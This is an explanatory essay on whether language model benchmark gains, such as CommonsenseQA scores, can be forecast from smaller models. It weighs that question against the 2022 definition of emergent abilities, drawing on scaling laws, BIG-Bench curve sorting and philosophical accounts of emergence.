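# Testing whether a language model's benchmark gain is predictable from smaller models, and what that says about emergence

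## What the test asks: model scale, benchmark scores and emergent abilities

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text before it. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing, and researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure what it can do. Larger training runs have generally brought higher benchmark scores, but they are so expensive that a developer can typically train the largest model only once, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues noted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It would therefore help to know the result in advance. One way to try is to train several small models, see how the score changes with size, and extend the trend to the size of the planned model.

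Forecasts of this kind also bear on whether an ability counts as emergent. In 2022 a group of researchers, most of them at Google, defined "emergent abilities" as those that extrapolation from smaller models fails to predict, so an ability that someone did forecast from smaller models does not seem to qualify. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, is a good case for examining this reasoning because researchers have called it both predictable and emergent, depending on how they ran the test.

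### Scale, accuracy and chance

Model scale means how large a model's training was, and it can be measured by parameters, training tokens or training compute. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training tokens are the words and word fragments in the text used for training. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that the training took, which *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts at about six floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter per token. OpenAI's GPT-3, described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs. Researchers sometimes use a fourth measure, the loss that the model reached, which is explained below.

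Two models can differ greatly in parameter count but have similar training compute. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its successor, Chinchilla, used about the same compute with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. Plotting scores against parameters therefore puts the better model well to the left of the worse one, while plotting them against compute puts the two at almost the same horizontal position.

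A scaling curve is a chart with model scale along the bottom, task score up the side and one point per model. The score is usually accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Accuracy is meaningful only when compared with the chance level, the score expected from guessing. With five answer options, the chance level is 20%, so a score of 21% is almost no evidence that the model can do the task. When the model has to produce the answer itself, as in a sum, the chance level is close to zero.

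### Why loss became forecastable

During training, developers track a different measure, the loss. For each token in a text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, based on the tokens before it. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and the loss rises to 3.0 if the probability is 0.05. The model's pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better.

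Kaplan and colleagues trained models from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion and found that this average falls along a power law. For models with plenty of data, trained for long enough, their fit was

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. For a model with 100 million parameters the formula gives a loss of 2.83, and for one with a billion it gives 2.38. Each doubling of $N$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, which is 0.95. Taking logarithms on both sides turns the formula into a straight line with a slope of −0.076, and this is what makes it useful: anyone with a handful of small models can draw the line through their losses and read off the loss of a larger one.

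The formula leaves out the amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models, put both parts of scale into one expression:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the beginning of a text never fully determines the rest. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit, gives the 2022 values more precisely than the original did, as $E$ = 1.6934, $A$ = 406.4, $\alpha$ = 0.3392, $B$ = 410.7 and $\beta$ = 0.2849. With these values, the predicted loss is 0.27 above $E$ for DeepMind's Gopher (0.05 from size and 0.22 from data) and 0.23 above $E$ for DeepMind's Chinchilla (0.09 and 0.14). Chinchilla has the lower predicted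 loss despite being smaller, because Gopher was trained on too little text for its size.

Such formulas are less reliable than the word "law" suggests. When the replicators refitted the same expression to 240 data points, they got a $\beta$ of about 0.37, much too far from the original estimate for chance to explain. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's extrapolations got worse as the compute gap widened between the runs used for the fit and the runs being predicted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning theory text, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model that is good for the regime in which it was fitted. Still, developers can forecast pretraining loss moderately far beyond the data, and they have planned their large runs around such forecasts.

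Scores on single tasks have been harder to predict. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues called it paradoxical that general performance improves predictably with scale, and tends to go along with better average results across many tasks, while performance on a specific task can jump abruptly. They compared this to weather forecasting, where a forecaster can predict next July's average temperature with some confidence but not the temperature on July 14th. Pretraining loss is an average over a vast number of tokens of every kind, and any one task is a tiny part of what the model's probabilities cover, so performance on that task can change quickly while the average loss barely changes.

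Accuracy adds another difficulty because it changes only when the right answer becomes more likely than the wrong ones. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) gives an example from the GPT-3 family. The researchers asked models of different sizes to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models put no significant probability on the correct name. Larger models put most of their probability on George Washington for both questions, which is correct only for the first. Still larger models answered both correctly. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with size, but scoring the second question only as right or wrong would have shown a series of failures followed by a success.

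### CommonsenseQA

The main example here is *CommonsenseQA*, a benchmark from November 2018 by Talmor, Herzig and colleagues at Tel Aviv University and the Allen Institute for AI. They wanted questions that people find easy but that a program cannot answer by word association. They started with ConceptNet, a database that links everyday concepts through relations such as "is located at" or "causes". They took one concept from it, such as "river", and three others that stand in the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". For each of the three, crowd workers wrote a question that had it as the answer and ruled out the other two. The workers then added two more wrong options, one from ConceptNet and one of their own.

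One of the resulting questions is "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" The options are waterfall, bridge, valley, stream and bottom. The answer is "bridge", although all five options relate to rivers and the wording suggests "waterfall".

The finished dataset has 12,247 questions. On a sample of 100, the majority vote of five people was right 88.9% of the time. The best model at the time, Google's BERT-large, scored 55.9% after further training on the dataset's training questions. A language model without that further training, which chose the answer it rated most probable, scored 26.1%. This last score is the closest early equivalent of those discussed in the rest of the subject, because researchers who forecast from small models usually want to know what a model can do from pretraining alone.

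Talmor and colleagues set aside a tenth of the questions for validation and a tenth for the final test. Researchers now commonly use the validation part, and *OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, prescribes all 1,221 of its questions. Each question changes the score by 0.08 percentage points, but chance can change it much more. A model that guessed blindly on all 1,221 would usually score between about 18% and 22%.

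CommonsenseQA dates from 2018, and its age is an advantage for forecasting from small models, even though it is a poor choice for ranking the strongest models of 2026. A forecast needs small models whose scores have already begun to move. On a benchmark hard enough to challenge a leading system, small models tend to score at chance, which leaves no trend to extend. On CommonsenseQA, a modest model can make some progress from the chance score of 20% towards the human score of 88.9%. *OLMES*, which covers CommonsenseQA and nine other popular benchmarks, is meant as a standard for models of widely different ability, so that developers can apply the same method to a model still in training and to a powerful finished one. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes a later family of models from the Allen Institute, follows the standard and explains that small models often need a format that scores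 each answer text separately, whereas larger models can work with the options listed in the prompt.

### The 2022 definition and its standard example

Four months after the Anthropic paper, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named the surprising cases "emergent abilities" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and add that such abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". They describe a scaling curve on which performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above chance. They compare this to a phase transition in physics, and they take the general idea of emergence, a quantitative change that produces a qualitative one, from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

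The definition does not fix the scale at which an ability emerges. Wei and colleagues stress that better data or a better training method can produce an ability in a smaller model. For instance, Google's PaLM performed above chance at 62 billion parameters on 14 tasks where GPT-3 had stayed near chance at 175 billion. It is therefore safest to read "smaller" and "larger" as comparisons within one family of models.

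In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) call the 2022 definition the one most used in the academic literature, but they lean towards a newer proposal by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, which requires evidence of a new and simpler mechanism inside the network. Under that proposal, a benchmark curve alone could not show whether an ability is emergent, however accurate the forecasts of it were. Drawing conclusions about emergence from forecasts depends on the 2022 definition, because that is the one that mentions extrapolation.

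Its best-known example is arithmetic with three-digit numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, put 2,000 random problems of each type to models of several sizes, in the form "What is 556 plus 497?", and counted an answer only if it matched exactly. Each prompt began with some solved examples. The results for addition, with the smaller sizes as Ganguli and colleagues report them, look like this:

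| Model size | Training compute | Three-digit sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| Models below 6 billion parameters | below about 10²² FLOPs | under 1% |
| 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs | 8% |
| 175 billion parameters | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs | 80% |

Wei and colleagues place the emergence of three-digit addition and subtraction at the 13-billion-parameter model, where accuracy first rises from near zero. Memorised answers do not explain the jump. The GPT-3 researchers searched the training data for their 2,000 addition problems and found only 17, and the model often made calculation errors such as failing to carry a one.

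A forecaster in 2020 who had only the models below 6 billion parameters would have seen scores that stayed just above zero. A straight line through those scores stays near zero at 175 billion parameters and misses the real result by almost 80 percentage points. Even with the 13-billion-parameter model added, the forecaster would have had only one score clearly above zero, and could not have told from accuracy alone whether the next model would score 15% or 80%. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases, many from BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks.

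To find out whether CommonsenseQA behaves like three-digit addition, researchers test a set of small models on the benchmark, fit a curve to those scores alone, and use the curve to predict the score of a much larger target model. They then run the target model and compare its score with the prediction. If the prediction was close, the ability is not emergent in the 2022 sense, because that definition covers only abilities that such a prediction would have missed.

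## Why a predictable ability is said not to be emergent

The reasoning that leads from a good forecast to a verdict about emergence is short enough to write out in full:

1. An ability is emergent only if extrapolation from smaller models could not have predicted it.
2. Extrapolation from smaller models did predict this ability.
3. So this ability is not emergent.

Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion, so the disagreement is about whether emergence requires unpredictability and what counts as having predicted a score.

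Wei and colleagues already reasoned this way in 2022. They discuss large general-purpose models that beat the best specialised systems of the time after seeing only a few solved examples. GPT-3 did so on two question-answering benchmarks, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on three arithmetic reasoning benchmarks, and Flamingo, which takes images as well as text, on six benchmarks of questions about pictures. Wei and colleagues call these results "not necessarily emergent since they have smooth, predictable scaling curves".

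They used much the same criterion to sort 210 tasks from BIG-Bench. Two of the researchers classified the curves by hand, labelling 67 tasks emergent and separating these from tasks on which scores rose smoothly and, in their words, "predictably". Another 40 tasks fitted none of their categories, in some cases because they had too few questions to give a clear curve.

### Whether absence implies unpredictability

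Wei and colleagues (2022) define an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They treat unpredictability as a consequence of this definition, not part of it, and introduce it with "thus" in the abstract and "hence" in the discussion. *Emergence*, a 2025 overview of the idea across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of their paper and defines emergence only as absence followed by presence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, quote the longer version that includes the "thus". The argument that a predictable ability is not emergent needs the longer version, so it depends on whether unpredictability follows from the definition.

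The claim that a predictable ability is not emergent is justified for one way of forecasting, which is to extrapolate from smaller models' scores. When every small model scores at chance, as the smaller GPT-3 models nearly did on three-digit sums, this method can only predict that larger models will also score at chance.

But a researcher can also measure the probability a small model gives each answer. In an invented example, the smallest model gives the leading wrong answer to a question eight times the probability of the correct one. That ratio is four for a model with ten times the training compute and two for a model with a hundred times. All three models get the question wrong, but the ratio halves with each tenfold increase in compute, so the trend points to a tie at a thousand times the smallest model's compute and a correct answer beyond that. A forecaster could predict the change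 before any model had answered correctly.

Wei and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence in six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA, a family of Google models, had scored close to chance up to about 27 billion parameters. On all six, the loss on the correct answer was already improving in those smaller models. They still called the tasks emergent, because they could not tell from the loss at what scale accuracy would start to rise. The three multiple-choice tasks suggest why. On these, the loss fell on the wrong answers as well as the right one, because larger models gave fewer extremely low probabilities to any answer. A model can therefore give the correct answer a higher probability without getting better at telling it from the others. Accuracy rose substantially only at the scale where the loss on the correct answer separated from the loss on the wrong ones.

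An ability that is absent in small models may still be predictable, but a forecaster needs evidence that bears on the choice between the answers. Researchers have since also made forecasts by further training small models on the task.

Wei and colleagues could reply that they never claimed more than this. They wrote that nobody could predict emergent abilities "simply" by extrapolating performance, and elsewhere that extrapolating a scaling law would not have "directly" predicted them. The fairest reading of the paper seems to be that its claim concerns only the extrapolation of benchmark scores. On that reading, the loss on the correct answer is irrelevant, and the conclusion they introduce with "thus" follows almost by arithmetic.

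A drawback of this reading is that whether an ability counts as emergent depends on the method of prediction. Two forecasters could study the same small models, one using accuracy and the other using the ratio between right and wrong answers. If only the second forecast succeeded, the ability would be emergent relative to the first method but not the second. It is also unclear which methods the word "simply" covers. A power law or an S-shaped curve takes only a little more work than a straight line and can give a very different answer.

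Whether an ability counts as emergent also depends on the models and the test, so a statement that it "is emergent" is incomplete without them. Wei and colleagues include TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, in their list of emergent abilities because DeepMind's Gopher rose more than 20 points above chance at its largest size. However, when they sorted the BIG-Bench tasks, they put the task of the same name among those on which models beat chance but scale made no consistent difference.

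### Sharp rises and missed forecasts

Discussions of emergence often conflate three properties that can occur separately. First, an ability may be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Comparing the two ends of the scaling curve is enough to show this. Second, the rise between the ends may be sharp, meaning that most of it happens over a small range of scale. Third, the rise may be unpredictable, meaning that nobody could have forecast the large model's score without seeing it, which the curve alone does not show. Wei and colleagues' comparison with a phase transition covers all three, since they describe such a transition as a dramatic change that studying smaller systems would not have revealed.

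Physical phase transitions show that a sharp change can be easy to forecast. Water cooling in a freezer stays liquid down to about 0 °C and then abruptly turns to ice. Anyone with a thermometer can predict when this will happen, because people have watched water freeze many times. Without that experience, temperature readings from 20 °C down to 5 °C would not help anyone predict it.

Language models improved abruptly on Word in Context, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and researchers did not expect it. In 2020 the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on the benchmark when given one solved example. The GPT-3 researchers suspected the model's design or its training objective and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Two years later PaLM, which also reads in one direction only, rose well above chance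 when Google scaled it from 62 billion parameters to 540 billion. Wei and colleagues cite this as a historical example of how scale can produce an ability that experts had expected to need a new design.

Gradual changes can also be predictable or unpredictable. Developers forecast the gradual fall of pretraining loss fairly well, but a benchmark score can change gradually and still be hard to forecast. Suppose a score rises by four points with each doubling of compute among the small models, but by only two points with each doubling after that. After five of these later doublings, the large model's score is ten points below a forecast based on the small models, although the score never jumped.

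Whether predictability rules out emergence depends on what "emergent" means. The argument is valid by definition if the word means "unpredictable from smaller models", but it fails if the word means "sharp", because a sharp change can be predictable. Water freezes abruptly even when someone has correctly predicted the temperature at which it will freeze.

If "emergent" means "absent, then present", whether a predictable ability can be emergent depends on the evidence used to predict it. A forecaster who extrapolates from small models' scores needs scores that have already risen above chance, because otherwise there is no trend to extend. The small models then already had some of the ability, so it was not emergent. A forecaster who uses other evidence, such as the ratio in the invented example above, may succeed even if every small model scores at chance. The ability is then still emergent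 in this sense, even though it was predicted. CommonsenseQA belongs to the first case whenever the small models in the fit score clearly above the 20% chance level.

### Hindsight and forecasts

Calling a score predictable may not mean that someone predicted it. Wei and colleagues called the record-setting results predictable when looking at curves that already included the largest models. Even if a complete curve looks smooth, its last point may have been impossible to predict from the earlier ones.

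GPT-3's three-digit addition is the standard example of emergence, but in hindsight a smooth curve can fit its scores. When the scores are plotted against the logarithm of training compute, a logistic (S-shaped) curve can pass exactly through those of the two largest models, 8% and 80%. Extended to smaller models, the same curve gives 0.9% for the model with 2.7 billion parameters and 0.3% for the one with 1.3 billion, which agrees with the report that models of that size scored under 1%.

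Without the two largest models, a second logistic curve, only half as steep, fits the remaining results about as well. It also gives 0.9% at 2.7 billion parameters. At 1.3 billion it gives 0.5% instead of 0.3%, a difference of about four correct answers in 2,000 problems, which could easily be chance. But at 175 billion parameters the steeper curve predicts 80% and the flatter one 16%, and a forecaster who had only the small models' results could not have chosen between them.

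Philosophers of science have long distrusted explanations given after the event. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Hempel and Oppenheim discuss explaining a person's action by motives guessed only after the action. They accept such explanations only if the guesses can be tested and general laws connect the motives to the action. Otherwise, the explanation has no predictive force. The same requirements apply to a curve fitted to benchmark scores that are already known.

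A proper forecast uses only the smaller models' results, and the forecaster chooses the models, the score and the type of curve without consulting the target model's result. The forecast can be made after the large model exists. Researchers often take a finished family of models, fit a curve to all but the largest and check whether it predicts the largest model's score. This is a fair test as long as they did not try several curves and keep the one that matched the known result.

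A correct forecast can also be too easy to count as evidence that an ability was predictable. Wei and colleagues list dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest models of 2022 scored no better than chance. A forecast of chance performance on those tasks would have been correct without predicting any ability. A forecast that the score will lie somewhere between 20% and 90% will also nearly always be correct. The argument therefore requires a forecast that predicts a gain over chance and is precise enough that it could have been wrong.

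### What a failed forecast leaves open

A failed forecast does not by itself show that an ability is emergent. The premise is that emergent abilities are unpredictable, but forecasts can also fail for other reasons.

A sound forecast can miss partly because the test set is small. One of the six tasks that Wei and colleagues examined for improving loss, on logical arguments, had only 32 questions. If a model's true accuracy on such questions is 40%, its score will usually fall between 23% and 57% by chance, so a correct forecast of 40% could miss by 15 points. Noise can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. On Word in Context, GPT-3 reached about 55% on the development questions when it saw several solved examples, slightly better than guessing, but Wei and colleagues note that this advantage disappeared on the separate test questions.

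The fitted curve may also have the wrong shape. A straight line fitted to the steep middle of an S-shaped curve will overshoot as the score approaches its ceiling, and one fitted to the flat beginning will undershoot. In both cases, a better formula might have predicted the score from the same small models. Sometimes the models are not comparable, for instance because the developer trained the largest one on better text than the rest.

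Researchers also disagree about which curves jump. Berti and colleagues report that the original BIG-Bench researchers counted identifying chemical elements among the tasks with a marked breakthrough. Wei and colleagues listed the corresponding task as smoothly increasing. If researchers can disagree about a curve when they can see all of it, a single missed forecast is weak evidence that an ability is unpredictable.

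One good forecast from smaller models is enough to show that a benchmark gain was predictable, but a failed forecast shows only that one method did not work with one set of models. To establish that the gain was unpredictable, a researcher would have to argue that no reasonable method would have done better.

### Emergence before language models

A century ago, philosophers were already arguing about emergence and prediction in wholes and their parts, such as whether the properties of water follow from those of hydrogen and oxygen. Their accounts do not carry over directly to language models, because small models are not parts of a large one. But they had already met the main difficulty with arguing that a predictable ability is not emergent, which is whether a thing is unpredictable in itself or only relative to what someone knows.

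Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, set a very high standard for emergence. He called the behaviour of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, "even in theory", from the most complete knowledge of its components, studied alone and in other combinations. He contrasted a clock with silver chloride. Someone who has never seen a clock can work out how it will behave from its springs and wheels and the laws of mechanics. But Broad thought a chemist has to examine silver chloride itself to learn its properties, because no known general law allows them to be deduced from silver and chlorine. He still accepted that the two elements fully determine those properties.

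By this standard, a failed forecast based on a few accuracy scores comes nowhere near showing emergence, because it uses only a tiny part of what there is to know about the small models. Broad also noticed that successful predictions can rely on a "suppressed premise", namely that a rule found in other cases also holds in this one. For example, people may predict how fast two taps will fill a tank together by adding their separate rates. The prediction will be wrong if the taps share a pipe and less water flows from each as a result. A benchmark forecast similarly assumes that the relation between scale and score continues up to the size of the target model.

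Hempel and Oppenheim rejected Broad's idea that something could be absolutely unpredictable before its first appearance. Their counterexample comes from chemistry, Broad's favourite subject. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used regularities among the known elements to predict a new one, and without a sample he correctly described several of its properties and those of its compounds. Chemists discovered the element, germanium, in 1886.

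Hempel and Oppenheim proposed that a property of a whole is emergent only relative to a theory, a way of dividing the whole into parts, and a list of those parts' attributes. The property is emergent if no one can use the theory to deduce it from the listed attributes. Whether a property counts as emergent therefore depends on all three. The volume of a brick wall follows by addition from the volumes of its bricks but not from the volumes of its molecules. And if the list of hydrogen's attributes includes its tendency to form a transparent liquid with oxygen, the transparency of water follows trivially. Since theories improve, Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that what is emergent today "may lose its emergent status tomorrow".

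*Reply to David L. Miller's Comments* (1948) responds to a critic who kept using "emergent" as a synonym for "unpredictable". It compares the sentence "Event E is unpredictable" to "Straight line l is parallel", which has no meaning until one adds what the line is parallel to. Similarly, calling an event unpredictable requires specifying the information used to predict it. An astronomer can predict a lunar eclipse from the laws of celestial mechanics and optics together with the positions and speeds of the bodies involved, but not from the laws alone.

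Treating small models as the parts from which a larger model's ability is predicted makes the argument about forecasts specific enough to be true or false. For example, three-digit addition was emergent relative to straight-line extrapolation from the accuracies of GPT-3 models below 6 billion parameters. This would remain true if someone later found a better forecasting method, because it describes the result of that extrapolation and not three-digit addition itself.

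Philosophers also had trouble with the word "simple". In *The status of emergence*, an essay from the early 1940s, the American philosopher Paul Henle called a characteristic emergent if its appearance forces a revision of the simplest theory that accounts for everything observed before it. Because people use simplicity to choose among hypotheses, he concluded that emergence probably "has to do with our knowledge only". Hempel and Oppenheim replied that nobody had a satisfactory definition of simplicity. A definition of emergent abilities that relies on what one can predict by "simply" extrapolating has the same problem.

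Bedau's later account in *Weak Emergence* (1997) gives the argument more support. Bedau wanted an innocent notion of emergence that suited the study of complex systems. In the version that Baker quotes in *Emergence and Simulation*, a system's large-scale state is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's small-scale rules and external conditions, "but only by simulation". The usual illustration is the Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all change together at each step according to one rule about their neighbours. The rule is simple, but often the only way to find out what a pattern will turn into is to run it.

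For a language model, the nearest equivalent of running the simulation is to train the large model and test it. A forecast from small models is a shortcut. If the forecast is accurate, training the large model was not the only way to learn its score, so the score is not weakly emergent, which is close to what the argument claims. But this applies only to the quantity that someone forecast. A forecast of 70% on CommonsenseQA's 1,221 validation questions implies that the model will answer about 855 correctly, but it doesn't show which ones. Finding that out may still require running the model.

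Philosophers disagree about whether weak emergence, in Bedau's account, depends on what people know. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* classifies weak emergence as novelty in the sense of unpredictability, and strong emergence as novelty in the sense of irreducibility. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that Bedau meant his notion to describe the world, but critics have objected that a condition about what one can derive describes only the people doing the deriving. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau counts weak emergence among the objective approaches.

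### A stricter standard from complexity science

In the 1972 essay that Wei and colleagues drew on for their definition, Anderson wrote that large aggregates of particles cannot be understood through "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles" (quoted by Berti and colleagues). His reason was that entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity, and understanding them takes research of its own. Although his remark looks like an early version of the claim about small and large models, he was defending the need for chemistry and biology alongside particle physics, not discussing whether a forecast had failed.

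Krakauer and colleagues, who work on complex systems and neuroscience, think the literature on language models has lost this part of Anderson's idea. In their account, emergence means that a system has become describable in a new and much shorter way, which does not require an abrupt change. Their example is a fluid, which could in principle be described by the position and momentum of every molecule. Fluid dynamics instead predicts its behaviour from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, which physicists call coarse-grained variables.

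Krakauer and colleagues' account of emergence does not require surprise. Fluids are a standard case of emergence, and engineers can predict their behaviour every day because it has a short description. If the account is right, the argument's premise that an emergent ability must be unpredictable is false, and a successful forecast gives no reason to deny that an ability is emergent.

On one account, the word "emergence" typically applies when a system meets at least some of five conditions. The first is that adding components produces a new internal organisation, and the second is that the system passes through something like a phase transition. The third is that it forms and uses compressed internal representations. The fourth is that it develops a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and the fifth is that it can use what it learned on one task to solve a different one. For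 language models, the same account requires at minimum that researchers identify coarse-grained variables inside the network that explain or predict its behaviour without the details of individual weights.

Krakauer and colleagues' reason for looking inside the network is that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. A crystal gets its properties from simple atoms following simple rules, without anyone putting those properties in. The developer of a language model adjusts every component to reproduce structure already in the text, so an impressive ability may be closer to something programmed than to something that arose by itself. They add that a half-written computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last loop, and nobody would describe the resulting jump in performance as emergence.

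Krakauer and colleagues are also cautious about evidence that others have found persuasive. Researchers trained OthelloGPT, a small network, only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it appears to have formed an internal representation of the board. This is the kind of finding that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, and it involved no increase in scale. But another study described the supposed board model as a large "bag of heuristics", and the evidence that the network uses it to choose legal moves was weak. They regard the case as undecided. They are more doubtful about jumps on benchmarks. They note that a different score may turn a jump into a gradual rise, and that nobody has conclusively shown the abilities to be new, general and absent from simpler models.

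The standard is hard to apply. Berti and colleagues adopt it and turn it into three checks: whether a simple circuit in the network tracks the ability, whether changing that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit explains the behaviour without the remaining weights. They add that researchers have yet to run these checks on most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued. A critic could also object that the developers who worried about emergence in 2022 had a different question, namely what their next model would be able to do. A reliable forecast of the CommonsenseQA score helps answer that question, whatever happens inside the network.

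## Reading the shape of a scaling curve

The easiest way to test whether a benchmark gain was predictable is to plot scores that developers have already published and classify the curve, which requires no forecast. A steady climb suggests that the gain was predictable, and a long flat stretch followed by a jump suggests that it was emergent. Most studies that report emergence rely on this kind of visual inspection, as O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*.

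### Sorting BIG-Bench by eye

Wei and colleagues sorted the 210 BIG-Bench tasks in this way. Their published lists divide them as follows:

| Shape of the curve | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Smooth rise with scale | 58 |
| Emergent, first above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
| Emergent, first above chance with PaLM | 42 |
| Flat, with no model better than chance | 45 |
| None of these | 40 |

The last row includes 27 tasks on which models beat chance but scale made no consistent difference, five on which larger models did worse, and six with too few questions or incomplete results. One of the remaining two is "arithmetic". Wei and colleagues noted that it emerged at a billion parameters, but they had no category for a jump at that size, so it is missing from the emergent count. They put "modified arithmetic" among the emergent tasks and several versions of "simple arithmetic" among the smooth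 ones.

The 67 emergent tasks matter a lot in the wider debate because they make up nearly half of the 137 emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the paper's lead author, counted, according to The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models*.

The two researchers who sorted the tasks worked together and agreed on every task they labelled emergent, so their agreement doesn't show how often two independent readers would differ. They set no numerical limit for how close to chance a score must be to count as "near-random", because they thought choosing one would be just as subjective. Suppose five models of increasing size score 25%, 27%, 29%, 31% and 60% on a test with four options, where chance is 25%. One reader may see four models close to chance and then a jump, while another sees a slow rise that speeds up. Researchers disagreed in this way about the chemical elements task mentioned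 earlier.

The 42 tasks in the PaLM row raise a separate problem. Wei and colleagues put a task there if every earlier model scored near chance and a PaLM model of any size did better, so a task could qualify even if the smallest PaLM model already had the ability. In that case, the change came with a new model family that differed from older ones in training data and design as well as scale, and extrapolating within the PaLM family might have worked well.

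A task's subject was a poor guide to the shape of its scaling curve. Wei and colleagues expected emergence to be common in reasoning tasks, but only two of the five subject labels with the highest share of emergent tasks involved reasoning, and the shares for arithmetic and mathematics were fairly low. Even translating a task could change the result. They classed a task on common misconceptions as emergent in English but flat in Russian.

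### Measures of sharpness

The BIG-Bench researchers also defined two measures of a scaling curve's shape. Linearity captures "the extent to which performance improves reliably with scale", and breakthroughness is meant to be high when a model learns a task only after passing a critical size. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) quote both descriptions in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, and Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give the formulas in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

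To calculate breakthroughness, a researcher lines up the models of one family from smallest to largest, with scores $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$, and computes

$$B = \pm\,\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

The numerator of breakthroughness is the gap between the best and worst scores, with a positive sign if the best score belongs to a larger model than the worst score and a negative sign otherwise. The denominator is the size of a typical step in score from one model to the next, based on the median of the squared steps. Linearity has the same numerator but uses the mean of the squared steps instead. One very large step raises the mean a lot but hardly affects the median, so a curve with one leap gets a high breakthroughness and a low linearity.

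Three invented series of scores on a five-option test, where chance is 20%, show how the two measures behave:

| Scores of five models (%) | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 21, 20, 22, 60 | 25 | 2.1 |
| 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 20, 26, 20, 27, 60 | 6 | 2.3 |

In the first series the steps are 1, −1, 2 and 38 points. The median of their squares (1, 1, 4 and 1,444) is 2.5, and its square root is 1.58. Breakthroughness is the range of 40 divided by 1.58, or about 25. In the second series every step is 10 points, so breakthroughness is 40 divided by 10, or 4.

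The third series has the same jump at the end as the first, but breakthroughness drops from 25 to 6 because the small models' scores fluctuate more. A test with few questions can easily produce such fluctuations. If two models guess blindly on 100 five-option questions, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, compared with 1.6 points on CommonsenseQA's 1,221 validation questions. The first and third series could therefore come from the same five models, tested once on a large benchmark and once on a small one. Linearity is more stable here, staying close to 2 in both series, but a low linearity can also mean that scores just go up and down.

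In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used breakthroughness, renamed "emergence score", to search BIG-Bench for possible emergent abilities. They cautioned that a high score "only suggests emergence", so they also analysed the tasks Wei had labelled by hand. Over 92% of those tasks used one of two all-or-nothing metrics.

Both measures describe sharpness rather than predictability, because their formulas include the largest model's score without comparing it with a forecast. They also leave out the chance level. On a five-option test, where chance is 20%, a leap from 40% to 80% counts the same as one from 20% to 60%, although small models that score 40% already have some of the ability. Both measures use model scale only to order the scores, so breakthroughness is 25 for the first series whether the last model had twice or a hundred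 times the training compute of the one before it.

### Gaps between model sizes

That last omission matters because developers release few sizes and space them unevenly. Wei and colleagues list eight GPT-3 models. Up to 13 billion parameters, each has less than three times the training compute of the one before. The next and last model has 175 billion parameters and 13.6 times the compute. The gap between the two largest models is even wider in DeepMind's two families, at about 43 times the compute for Gopher and 66 times for Chinchilla. Wei and colleagues cite both families as showing emergence on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, because the models with 7 billion parameters scored around chance and the largest ones scored far above it. These curves don't show whether the rise in between was gradual.

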